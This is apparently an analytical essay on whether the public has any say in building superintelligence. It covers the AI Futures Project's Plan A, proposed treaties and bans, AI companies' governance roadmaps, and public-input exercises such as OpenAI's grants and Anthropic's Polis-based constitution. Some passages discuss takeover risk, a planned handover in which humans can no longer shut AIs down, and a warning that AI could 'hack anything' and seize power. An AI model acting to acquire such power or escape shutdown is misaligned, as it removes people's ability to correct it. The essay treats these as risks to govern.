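Two detailed accounts trace the story year by year. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the story, explains it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) and stresses that the opinions there are his own. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) covers the 90-page text and several of its supplements. Hamamoto, a Japanese consultant, used AI to help write the article and had to correct several mistakes in the first version, so his account is less reliable than the text itself, but it gives more of the political detail than Alexander's.

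In the story, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027, but as Hamamoto puts it, the act "doesn't fundamentally change the situation". AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 presidential election, and both candidates try out increasingly dramatic ideas about it. In 2029 the President declares that the mad race toward superintelligence must end and proposes international cooperation, which China accepts.

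The plan is most democratic at this point, when the winner of a US election about AI takes major action on it. How far voters authorized the deal depends on what the candidates promised. If the winner ran on a joint slowdown with China and the loser ran against it, voters came close to choosing it. But the candidates might have offered other ideas. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why candidates trying to outdo each other would not promise to take over the AI companies, which would be easier to explain at a rally than inspections of Chinese datacenters.

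Two executives make the deal. The President proposes it, and the Chinese leadership, which faces no competitive elections, agrees to it. Kokotajlo seems to expect the real-world opportunity for a deal to come from the executive too. According to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian news report that draws on the Washington Post, he expects a US president to panic about AI at some point, and hopes that ideas like Plan A will be part of the public debate by then. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the result to a fairy tale in which the world's leaders suddenly put aside politics, personal interest and greed.

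Congress might have to act on the deal even if the President didn't want it to. Under the deal, governments tell chipmakers to sell only to licensed customers, and all new training runs stop for a time. An American company that received such an order could sue, and a court would ask which law allowed it. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that outside experts can tell an agency what is going on in a datacenter, but that this does not create legal authority, adjudication procedures or institutional legitimacy. Congress could supply the legal authority by passing a law, but its members could also refuse.

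### Who raises the ceiling?

After the first pause, companies resume training AI in monitored datacenters, under a limit on how capable the AI may be. In Astral Codex Ten's version, the two governments raise this limit together, at the same rate, and other countries join as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". These countries follow the rules and in return get datacenters, access to AI and a share of the wealth. Alexander calls their inclusion a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary.

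In the full scenario, most of the world joins a body called the Consortium. When its members disagree about whether a training method is safe, the outcome depends on what a majority of nations think, weighted by their bargaining power. The split of computing power and robots is similar. The United States gets 35%, China gets 20%, and everyone else gets 45%, which goes mainly to nuclear powers and countries with datacenters or chip factories. A country without nuclear weapons or a chip industry would have as much to lose from a disaster as any other, but hardly any influence over how much risk the Consortium takes.

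The plan is much more specific about what happens if the deal breaks down. China would build new datacenters in Canada, and the United States would build some in Mongolia, so that each country could expect to lose those datacenters if it cheated. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. The aim is to destroy machines, not to kill people, but Canadians and Mongolians would be living beside facilities built partly to be easy to attack. They seem to have a particularly strong claim to a vote on the arrangement.

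Critics of the plan point out that two governments would want rules for settling disputes before giving each other the means to cripple their economies. A member of the team replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, that they would welcome a better design, and that even if countries settled disputes case by case, the plan would be a large improvement on the present. He is probably right about that, since a few companies now decide how fast to go. But the gap is a serious problem for public consent, because a citizen cannot tell whether her government's vote counts for anything if there is no rule for counting votes.

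Plan A is much better on openness. It would make almost all AI research public, whereas Aschenbrenner would move it into secure facilities and OpenBrain informs about 50 officials. Outside scientists, journalists and rival companies could see how each model was trained and warn of dangers. The public would know enough to demand a vote, though the plan would not give it one.

### The pause from 2035 and the handover around 2040

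By 2035 the best AI matches top human experts in every field, and the Consortium stops making it more capable. Researchers, most of them AIs, spend the following years learning how to prevent misalignment. Astral Codex Ten describes a debate during these years about what values AIs should have, and how far they should follow government orders, the general will of humanity or their own search for moral truth. It predicts that in the end each country will either put its own values into its AIs or leave that choice to companies and individuals, and that the AIs will then bargain with each other over conflicts.

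Voters could still replace their governments during these years. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project hopes for trustworthy AI forecasters that could tell voters and politicians convincingly which policies would go well. With this help, the public might make a far better informed decision about superintelligence than it could today. But AIs would then be advising people on whether to give more power to AIs while, according to the plan itself, nobody yet knows for certain that they can be trusted.

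Economic changes could also reduce voters' power. In Hamamoto's figures, the share of people with jobs falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038. Americans live increasingly on a "citizen's dividend", which rises from $45,000 per adult in 2032 to about $1 million in 2035. Fees on computing power and robots fund most of it. People outside the United States get an average of $9,000 in 2035, a difference that the AI Futures Project calls a concession to political reality and does not defend as fair. Americans who receive a million dollars a year from AI might hesitate to vote for less AI, and those without jobs cannot strike. On the other hand, people this rich have little need to hurry, and might be happy to leave the pause in place for another 50 years.

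Around 2040, once everyone is very certain that the AIs are aligned, governments hand over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". Presidents and party leaders still make day-to-day policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles, and if someone attempts a coup and orders a launch, the AI refuses. In Hamamoto's account, regulators gradually loosen the rules that had slowed progress, and people hand over more and more institutions and equipment until they could no longer shut the AIs down even if they wanted to. The careful move to superintelligence begins around this point.

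There is a case that the handover to AI in Plan A protects democracy. In the United States today, the President alone can order a nuclear launch, and voters cannot stop it once it has begun. An AI that reliably refused to take part in a coup would protect the next election. But the handover ends the public's power to withdraw, so it arguably needs a vote more than any other step in Plan A, and having regulators loosen restrictions is a weak way to authorize it. Because the Constitution makes the President commander in chief, giving an AI the last word over missiles would arguably require a constitutional amendment, which takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. That is about as demanding as authorization gets in American law, but a plan with ten years to spare would have time to seek it.

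In Alexander's account, the AIs then make the final decision about timing. He writes that if they say they need until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence will be safe, people should give them until 2100. Afterwards the superintelligences help to chart the future "in consultation with human governments". If that consultation carried little weight, the governments could end up in roughly the same position as Arnstein's residents, who had a chance to be heard but no way to insist.

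Voters asked to approve Plan A at the start would also want to know its odds of success. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, estimates a 72% chance that the plan avoids a takeover by misaligned AI and a 42% chance that it leads to a great future. He has little confidence in the exact numbers, but he thinks racing ahead would be far worse, with a 25% chance of avoiding takeover and a 10% chance of a great future. An honest ballot paper would have to include the risk, roughly one in four by his estimate, that humans lose control even under the recommended plan.

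### Turning Plan A into law

Soon after publication, a supporter asked in an online discussion which bill he could urge his representatives to back. Another participant answered that Plan A had too many points of failure and that people should push for Plan S instead. Plan S, in which a new president says that nobody needs to build god, is the AI Futures Project's name for an indefinite halt.

A legislature can vote on a ban in one afternoon, and its members will know roughly what they voted for. Plan A is harder to authorize in a single vote because the legislature cannot decide in 2029 on every increase in the ceiling up to 2040. It would have to delegate most of the plan to regulators and diplomats, or insist on voting again at fixed stages, for example before the end of the 2035 pause.

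The group has since moved closer to legislation. In August 2026, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, it published the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for domestic regulation. Hamamoto lists four options:

- a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including the ones that companies use only internally;
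- minimum shares of computing power for outside customers (say 70%) and for transparent safety work (say 25%);
- a limit on how capable an AI may be if a company uses it to automate AI research;
- a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would enforce.

If the United States acted at home first, Congress would probably have a larger role than it has in the scenario, where the deal with China comes first. Under the last option, though, Congress could still delegate much of the decision. Assessors can estimate whether a new model has a 1% or a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe, but they have no special authority to say which of these risks the public should accept. Elected representatives would decide how much risk to permit if Congress wrote the number into the law, but the assessors would decide if Congress told them to choose a sensible number.

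On 30 September, Kokotajlo asked a US Senate subcommittee for much more transparency about the AI industry, and for a cut in the share of computing power that the leading labs use to automate AI research, from around half to something like 10%. Neither request was for a vote on superintelligence itself.

### How a ban could end

Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes that governments prevent AGI and superintelligence by capping the computing power that companies may use to train and run an AI. He would add stricter liability for developers and safety rules that tighten as systems become more capable, general and autonomous. A cap has the advantage that a legislature can write it into a statute as a number and citizens can see whether it has changed. But whoever has the power to change the number can also lift the ban. If the statute lets an agency update the cap as technology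 improves, a technical revision could one day permit superintelligence without a debate.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would delay superintelligence until safeguards exist. Each country would join through its own procedures, some of which give the public's representatives more say than others. The US Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote. In Britain, the government ratifies treaties, and the House of Commons can delay ratification by objecting but does not have to vote in favour. American presidents also make many international agreements without sending them to the Senate, so a deal like the one in Plan A could begin with only a President's signature.

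A vote at the start may help a deal last, because a president who inherits an agreement has less reason to leave it if his own party voted for it. Astral Codex Ten uses two nuclear agreements to illustrate how such deals fall apart. START and New START, between Washington and Moscow, held for decades, while the 2015 agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26. President Obama never submitted the Iran agreement as a treaty. Most senators opposed it, but a minority of 42 blocked a vote of disapproval, and Obama's successor left the agreement in 2018. This is thin evidence, and the Senate's approval did not stop Russia from suspending New START in 2023.

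A ban can also end without anyone deciding to lift it. The AI Futures Project thinks Plan S might be better than Plan A, but that even a well-run version would plausibly collapse into another dangerous race within a decade or so. Superintelligence would then arrive because one government cheated or withdrew and the others followed, without certification from scientists or buy-in from the public.

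A president can sometimes withdraw the United States from a treaty without asking Congress. George W. Bush did so in 2001, when he gave six months' notice that the country was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Senate had approved in 1972. If a future president could leave a superintelligence treaty the same way, one person could undo what two-thirds of the Senate had agreed to. Congress could guard against this in two ways. It could pass the ban as an ordinary law, as ControlAI wants countries to do before any treaty. The law would then bind American companies until Congress repealed it, even if the president left the treaty. Congress could also try to restrict withdrawal itself, as it did in 2023 with a law that forbids a president to take the country out of NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. The courts have not yet ruled on whether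 that restriction is constitutional.

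## What say do the AI companies' own roadmaps give the public?

AI companies have also published plans for superintelligence. Unlike ControlAI or the AI Futures Project, they can start carrying out their plans without persuading lawmakers. OpenAI has made grander promises to the public, while Anthropic has described in more detail what governments should be able to stop. Both have explained why they are building the technology, but that is different from asking for permission to build it.

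### The board that the world would elect

In 2016, Sam Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI, then less than a year old, was planning to "allow wide swaths of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board". He said that if he were an outsider, he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" Both remarks appear in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, an opinion piece that accuses the AI companies of tyranny.

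How much say the elected board would have given the public depends on its powers, which the remark doesn't specify. If the board could have ordered OpenAI to stop, people in countries such as Nigeria and Peru would have had elected representatives who could veto at least one company's work, years before that work became dangerous. If the board could only advise, OpenAI would have consulted an unusually large electorate but could have ignored its views.

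OpenAI never held the worldwide election that Altman had described to a magazine. Truthdig concludes that he was "outright lying", citing the company's actual board, whose members include a former chief technology officer of Facebook, a retired US Army general and a computer scientist from Carnegie Mellon. The board's membership doesn't show that he lied, because he could have announced the plan in good faith and then dropped it, and a worldwide election would have been a strange undertaking for a small research lab. But his remark bound nobody, and the people who would have had a vote had no way to insist on one.

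### "Bounds and defaults"

By 2023 OpenAI was offering the public a narrower say. In "Planning for AGI and beyond", published that February, Altman called for public consultation on major decisions. He hoped for a global conversation about how to govern AI systems, distribute their benefits and share access to them, questions that assume someone will build the systems.

Three months later, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They used "superintelligence" to mean AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI", and thought it conceivable that AI would exceed experts in most fields within ten years. They wrote that people around the world "should democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems". They admitted they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this, but said they would experiment.

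A bound is something the AI will not do for anyone, such as help a customer make nerve gas. A default is how it behaves until a user changes the setting, such as whether it swears. On the five-part test, this promise does well on who decides, since it includes everyone and not only Americans, and "decide" suggests a binding result. It does badly on what question people are asked, because they could refuse a behaviour but not the system itself. If the world voted that no AI may help to design its successor, that bound might come close to a refusal, but nothing in the article suggests that OpenAI had this in mind.

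OpenAI also wanted "strong public oversight" of decisions to deploy the most powerful systems. It proposed an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, that could audit any AI project above a certain size and restrict its deployment. Governments would presumably run the agency, which would give voters some indirect influence over it.

The article then gives two reasons why OpenAI was building superintelligence despite the dangers. The first is that it would lead to a much better world. The second is that stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", because costs fall every year, more and more groups are working on it, and a ban would require something like a global surveillance regime.

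Voters could weigh the benefits, and OpenAI might well win the vote if AI is going to make life astonishingly better.

The difficulty of stopping is a more serious reason not to ask the public, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own proposals. The agency it proposes would track computing power and energy use, and the leading developers might agree to limit growth in capability to a certain rate per year. If inspectors can enforce a limit of 20% a year, they can probably enforce a limit of zero. OpenAI could reply that a ban has to hold against everyone indefinitely, while a limit on growth only has to hold for the leading developers until safety research catches up. That difference is real, but falling costs and a growing number of developers would weaken a limit on growth as well.

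In September 2026, OpenAI went further and called for mandatory national safety rules. If Congress passed them, it would have a say over how companies develop AI.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a roadmap that Google DeepMind researchers published in April 2025, sorts the dangers of AGI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks are harms that come from many people, organizations and AI systems interacting, without any one of them being at fault. The roadmap concentrates on technical ways to prevent misuse and misalignment, and sets structural risks aside. The question of who may decide to build AGI fits best under structural risks. A technical paper can reasonably leave that question out, and the omission doesn't show that the researchers oppose giving the public a say.

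Mark Zuckerberg's short letter on "personal superintelligence", from July 2025, is closer to a political statement. He wanted Meta to give everyone a superintelligence for pursuing their own goals, and contrasted this with companies that would direct it centrally towards automating all valuable work. His plan would spread power widely, but in the terms of Seger and colleagues, it would democratize the use of AI but not its governance.

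### Who signs off at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at the company, explained how he thought the policy and much else would have to work. He stressed that this was his own view and not a company commitment.

In Bowman's account, Anthropic's board gives final approval for decisions such as releasing a new frontier model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, supports the board. The public elects neither the board nor the trust. Bowman expected the board to decide sensibly, but recognized that outsiders would need a reason to trust it. He thought the most obvious remedy was to commit in advance to defer to particular outside organizations, possibly including government bodies. But no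 organization was yet competent and widely trusted enough for this role, which he called the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic could not address directly.

*The Checklist* divides the future into three chapters, and Bowman listed no tasks for the last one, when AI is broadly superhuman. He hoped that governments and other institutions would have taken over the major decisions by then. If Anthropic still had to make them, he wrote, its main objective should be to help hand them to institutions with "the democratic legitimacy, and the wisdom, to make them well". He added that some of these institutions might not exist yet.

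Bowman wrote plainly that some decisions should not be the company's to make, which is unusual for someone inside a leading AI company. But he also wrote that by the time those decisions are handed over, Anthropic would probably have made its most important decisions already. The public could then influence what happens next, but not whether to build superintelligence in the first place. The earlier chapters contain some twenty tasks, from interpretability research to protecting the company's secrets, but none is to set up the legitimate institutions that the last chapter needs. Bowman did suggest offering AI tools that help people reach consensus and make important decisions well.

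When Bowman wrote, the Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not make a model adequately safe. In February 2026 the company replaced it with a third version. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change was that a pause by one company may only let a less careful one get ahead. But Anthropic did not need anyone else's agreement to make it. Dario Amodei has described this flexibility as an advantage of voluntary policies over legislation, because early safety requirements often miss the biggest risks. It also means that the public cannot rely on a voluntary policy to still be in force when it is needed.

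### Is Congress too slow?

Amodei's view of government changed across the several long essays he published in 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) called humanity's passage through powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". He thought it deeply unclear whether our social and political systems were mature enough for the power they were about to receive.

In February, Amodei discussed the constitution that Anthropic writes for its AI, Claude, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Lovely recounts that Amodei suggested "systems of representative government" might one day have input into it. Amodei said he would not do this yet "because the legislative process is so slow", and he applied the same reasoning to AI regulation. Input is only consultation, so Anthropic would still decide the final text if it adopted the idea.

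By June he wanted much more from legislators. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared Congress to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the years it takes Congress to act. This time his conclusion was that Congress should hurry up. He asked for a law modelled on aviation safety, with these main parts:

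- Outside testers would check the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three.
- The government could block a model's deployment if it found the risk unacceptable, but only on those four grounds.
- Companies would have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

Anthropic as a company has taken the same line, writing that transparency alone is "not sufficient" against the most serious risks.

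Congress can act quickly when it is frightened, which weakens the case for leaving legislatures out because they are slow. It authorized military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Such haste has drawbacks, and presidents were still using that resolution two decades later against groups that had not existed in 2001. But those drawbacks are a reason to give Congress more time to debate, and AI companies could do so by slowing down, since they control part of the timetable.

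The public appears in Amodei's June essay mainly as a source of pressure. He wrote that people are worried because they correctly see that the risks are real, and he rejected the view, popular in his industry, that AI needs better marketing. He called their concern "democratic accountability working as it should". This is more respectful than treating voters as ignorant, but worry does not hold anyone to account unless someone with power acts on it. In the essay, that role belongs to a legislature. Amodei also worried that AI would become too powerful to entrust fully to either companies or governments, so each would need checks on its power. His example of a check on companies was Anthropic's own Trust.

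### Pacing the frontier

In the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", AI company employees asked the US government to support an international slowdown. Voters' influence would therefore come through the officials they had elected. The signatories have a power that most people lack, because a company cannot easily build a model if its researchers refuse to work on it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September. He warned that AI would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic CEO warns AI race is moving faster than humanity can control* (2026).

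Days later, Amodei (2026) took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. The second step is "Democratic Coordination", and the third is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as possible. Under pacing, companies would keep training models but take long enough to make them safe.

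The name of the second step refers to AI companies in democratic countries, which would agree with each other on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Executives would make the decisions, but they would need government support for some of them, probably because agreements between competitors to hold back their products can break antitrust law. Amodei also wanted legislation, but in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that "passing laws can take time" and that companies should set standards in parallel.

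Amodei also wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and added in the same sentence that pacing would bring more time for "the necessary public deliberations". Lovely quotes only the first part, which is a little unfair to Amodei, who evidently thinks the public has something to discuss. Still, Amodei calls for the public to have a say in how people use AI, and mentions the deliberations as a further benefit of going slower.

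Altman agreed that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier AI development and promised the same access for evaluators. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted much of Amodei's diagnosis but asked whether the AI industry should police itself. Anthropic was leading the race Amodei wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has a lot to gain from a rule that preserves the current ranking. This does not make the proposal bad, but it is a reason for someone else to set the pace.

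Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". For a while, the chief executives wanted to go slower than the elected President. His remark was neither a law nor a decision on a particular project, so it did not authorize superintelligence, but it shows that involving the government need not lead to more caution.

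In a CBS interview that month, quoted by Lovely, Amodei said he might give up the technology to "the right combination of governments". Asked whether he would hand over the company, he spoke instead of "some kind of oversight, some kind of joint governance". He feared that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a company could. That fear is reasonable, but joint governance would take years to set up, and in June he had written that the country of geniuses was likely if AI kept improving at its current rate for only another year or two. On that schedule, the country of geniuses would arrive before the joint governance meant to oversee it.

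Amodei's legislative proposals became more specific at the end of November. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he now wanted regulators to be able to block a model's training and its use inside the company, as well as its release. This would close the gap that left the British government uninformed in AI 2027. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, and an expert agency could extend the wait. The agency would set capability thresholds that no model could pass without matching improvements in safety. Amodei gave no figures for these thresholds.

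If Congress passed all this, it would do quite well on the five-part test. Officials acting under a statute would decide before a model existed, they could refuse, and their decisions would bind the company. Diario TI adds that the federal law would be a minimum, so states could demand more. In about half the states, citizens can put laws on the ballot, so they could still vote directly on stricter rules. A federal law that overrode state laws would prevent this.

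Anthropic's own steps were smaller. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it also adopted a 14-day waiting period before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared this to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 85 when they ought to stop. Both measures are mainly about safety and shouldn't be judged only by how much time they give for public debate. But Amodei had promised that pacing would help with public debate too, and 14 days is very little time for that. Ireland's citizens' assembly spent five weekends over about five months on abortion alone, and the referendum came a year later.

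### Lovely's objection and the best reply to it

On 26 November 2026, four days before those proposals appeared, Lovely argued that a legitimate democratic process for AI would have to begin with whether to build it. He asked Amodei whether the American public, or the public of any other country, would choose to build a technology designed to replace its own labour. He also asked whether any public would approve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, if the decision were made by a citizens' assembly or a referendum on the scale of Brexit.

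Lovely expects the answer to be no every time. But his objection is that Amodei did not ask Americans before he started, and it would hold even if 80% of them would have voted yes.

Amodei has asked for a law that would bar AI companies from training or releasing a model without a regulator's permission. Such a law would make them subordinate to government in the way an aircraft maker is, so Lovely goes too far when he writes that there seems to be no world in which Amodei would accept a fully subordinate position to any government. But Lovely is right that the regulator would answer a different question from the one Lovely raises.

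Amodei (2026) comes closest to a reply in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he describes how he entered the field. He recalls "the basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all", and people who asked whether AI's benefits were worth its risks. He came to think that the chance of disaster depended on how carefully people built AI, whereas they had treated it as fixed, like a throw of dice. For him, the question was therefore "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*".

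Amodei is surely right that care changes the risk. A good surgeon loses far fewer patients than a bad one, and tells the patient so, but the patient still decides whether to have the operation. Amodei describes the question that Lovely wants to put to the public as one he faced when choosing his own career.

Amodei's other argument is that refusing would not work. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes him as writing that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes it can be safe. If several countries can build superintelligence, no single country's voters can decide whether it will exist, and Americans who voted no might only be choosing who builds it. This is his best reply, and an honest referendum campaign would have to make it prominent.

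But the competition is a reason to vote yes, and voters can weigh it for themselves. They might think a treaty with China is more achievable than Amodei does, or they might prefer to risk coming second. The companies are also partly responsible for the competition. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence pushes others to race too. If so, Anthropic helped create the rivals that now make a refusal look pointless. However, Anthropic did not create the Chinese government's interest in AI, so that part of the argument still holds.

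Amodei added in brackets that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be safe, "we would stop". That is a serious promise for a company worth so much, but it leaves the decision with Anthropic and makes it depend on what Anthropic believes about safety.

A model can be safe and still lack public consent. Suppose that in 2028 a new model passes every test for biology, hacking and loss of control, and can do the job of nearly every accountant, lawyer and programmer in the country for a few dollars a day. Under Amodei's June proposal, the government could not block it, because job losses are not among the four grounds for doing so. He proposes wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who keep their staff and perhaps a basic income, which might all be good policy. A programmer who would rather keep her job could vote for a larger payment, or for a Congress that would pass a different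 law.

Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by calling for a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control", and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to impose one, Common Dreams reported. If Congress voted on the bill, elected representatives would decide whether companies may build such AI at all. Lovely says the process should have started with that decision.

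## What did the companies' public-input exercises let people decide?

In May 2023 OpenAI wrote that people around the world should decide on the bounds and defaults of AI systems, but that it did not know how they could do so. Three days later, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic ways of "deciding what rules AI systems should follow". Anthropic and Meta ran their own exercises that year, and OpenAI consulted the public again in 2025.

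### Ten grants

The winning teams had about three months to build a prototype, try it on at least 500 people and publish a report. They also had to make their code open source. OpenAI suggested eight questions, such as when an AI assistant may give medical advice, and whether an image generator should draw a varied set of people when asked for "a CEO". Teams could write their own questions, but the grants covered only questions about how models behave. OpenAI explained that this would let it train a model on the public's answer and compare that model with the original.

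It also encouraged questions that need more than a yes or no answer. This is sensible advice for learning how a large group can write a policy, but it also steered the teams away from asking whether anyone should build superintelligence, which is mainly a yes-or-no question.

OpenAI said the experiments were not binding "(at least for now)" and called them a complement to government regulation. But it also described the grants as a step towards democratic processes for overseeing AGI "and, ultimately, superintelligence", so it is fair to ask how much they contributed to that goal.

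Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance picked the ten winners.

### Value cards and vaccine policies

One winner, the Democratic Fine-Tuning team, tried to find out what people value without asking them to vote on slogans. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman developed its method, which builds a "moral graph" in three steps:

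1. A chatbot presents a hard case, such as a Christian girl who asks an AI for advice about having an abortion. It asks the participant what the AI should pay attention to when it answers, and why, and writes the result on a "value card" that the participant can correct.
2. Participants see pairs of cards with a short story about someone who used to act on the first value and now acts on the second. They judge whether that person has become wiser.
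3. Each such judgement adds weight to an arrow from one card to the other. The values that the arrows lead to come out on top.

A representative sample of 500 Americans tried the process on three deliberately divisive cases. About 89% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value had not come top. In the abortion case, values from women who had sought advice about abortion often rose to the top, although nobody had named them as experts.

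The result is impressive on a topic where Americans rarely agree, but it measures how participants felt about the process, not whether a model trained on the graph would treat the girl well. The chatbot also had a lot of influence, because participants judged its wording of each other's values.

The Collective Dialogues team looked for policies that people would support across party lines. Every guideline that its American participants produced, including those on how an AI should talk about vaccines, had the support of more than 72% each of Democrats, independents and Republicans. In each session, the majority outvoted a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop an AI from answering. On average, 85% of participants backed a clause requiring the policy to change regularly as AI's capabilities develop, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024).

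Many of the teams found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next, so a single consultation is weak evidence of what people will want in a year. Some found that participants recruited online were more optimistic and enthusiastic about AI than others. If a company recruited people the same way to ask whether to build superintelligence, the sample would lean towards yes before anyone had heard an argument. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organization, had trouble transcribing discussions in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon because speech recognition worked poorly in those languages.

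Many teams also found that people who had taken part became more hopeful about the public's ability to help guide AI.

### What OpenAI did next

In January 2024 OpenAI announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for collecting public input and using it to shape its models. The grant teams' work did not clearly continue in the form they had left it. As of January 2025, the code repository that OpenAI (2023) had set up for them had last changed in March 2024.

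OpenAI next turned to its Model Spec, the written rules for how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported pilot studies with around 1,000 people in early 2025, and in August OpenAI published the results of a full exercise in *Collective alignment* (2025). Tyna Eloundou, a core contributor to *Collective alignment*, had also co-written the 2024 plan.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, around a third of them in the United States, and all of them could read English. Each participant got between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the rankings. OpenAI did not ask participants to read the Spec.

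OpenAI then gave the same answers to an AI model and told it to rank them according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of answers, a random ranking would score 50%. The model had also learned from earlier data about human preferences, so it might agree with people partly for reasons unrelated to the Spec.

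Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase, a site that summarizes AI news, reports that OpenAI clarified its rules to allow political content for broad audiences, refused to allow political content tailored to particular people or groups, and put off a decision on erotica.

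OpenAI had a good reason to refuse tailored political content. Someone who ranks four answers to one prompt is thinking about that conversation, while the company has to consider what happens if a campaign sends a million personalized messages. But OpenAI could have explained this to the participants and asked them again. It never checked the final proposals with them, which it listed as a limitation of the study.

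OpenAI also wrote that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. Platform-level rules are at the top, and neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override them. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that the public should decide on both bounds and defaults. The public has had some influence over the defaults but much less over the bounds.

By the time it published *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI was describing collective alignment as a way to help "keep humanity in control of how AI is used". That would require a process that can overrule OpenAI, but in 2025 OpenAI overruled participants.

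### How Polis finds agreement

Anthropic went further than OpenAI in one respect, by training a model on what the public had written. It did this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in detail.

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but it could not match them by race. Anthropic included only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in the pilots had been confused and gone off topic. Huang and colleagues thought this screening would not bias the sample too much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But far fewer people talk about a technology than have heard of it, and the results will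 also affect those who never discuss it.

The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organizers supplied 21 statements to start with, and seven of those came from Anthropic's existing constitution. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. Together they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. (Both published accounts give an average of 34 votes per person, but the totals work out at 38.)

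Polis stores each person's votes as a row in a table. With hundreds of statements, the table is too large to picture, so Polis uses principal component analysis to place people on a flat map that preserves as much of the difference between them as possible. People who vote alike end up close together. K-means clustering then finds groups on the map. It places a few centre points, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The groups come from how people voted, and Polis does not need to know anyone's party or age.

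Anthropic's participants fell into two groups, with 708 and 386 members before the researchers removed invalid entries. Next, the researchers gave every statement a score for "group-aware consensus". For a statement *s*, they estimated the share of each group that agrees with it and multiplied the shares together:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A score of 1 means that everybody agrees with a statement, and a score of 0 means that nobody in at least one group does. Statements needed a score of about 0.723 to get into the constitution. The figures below are invented, except for the group sizes and the threshold.

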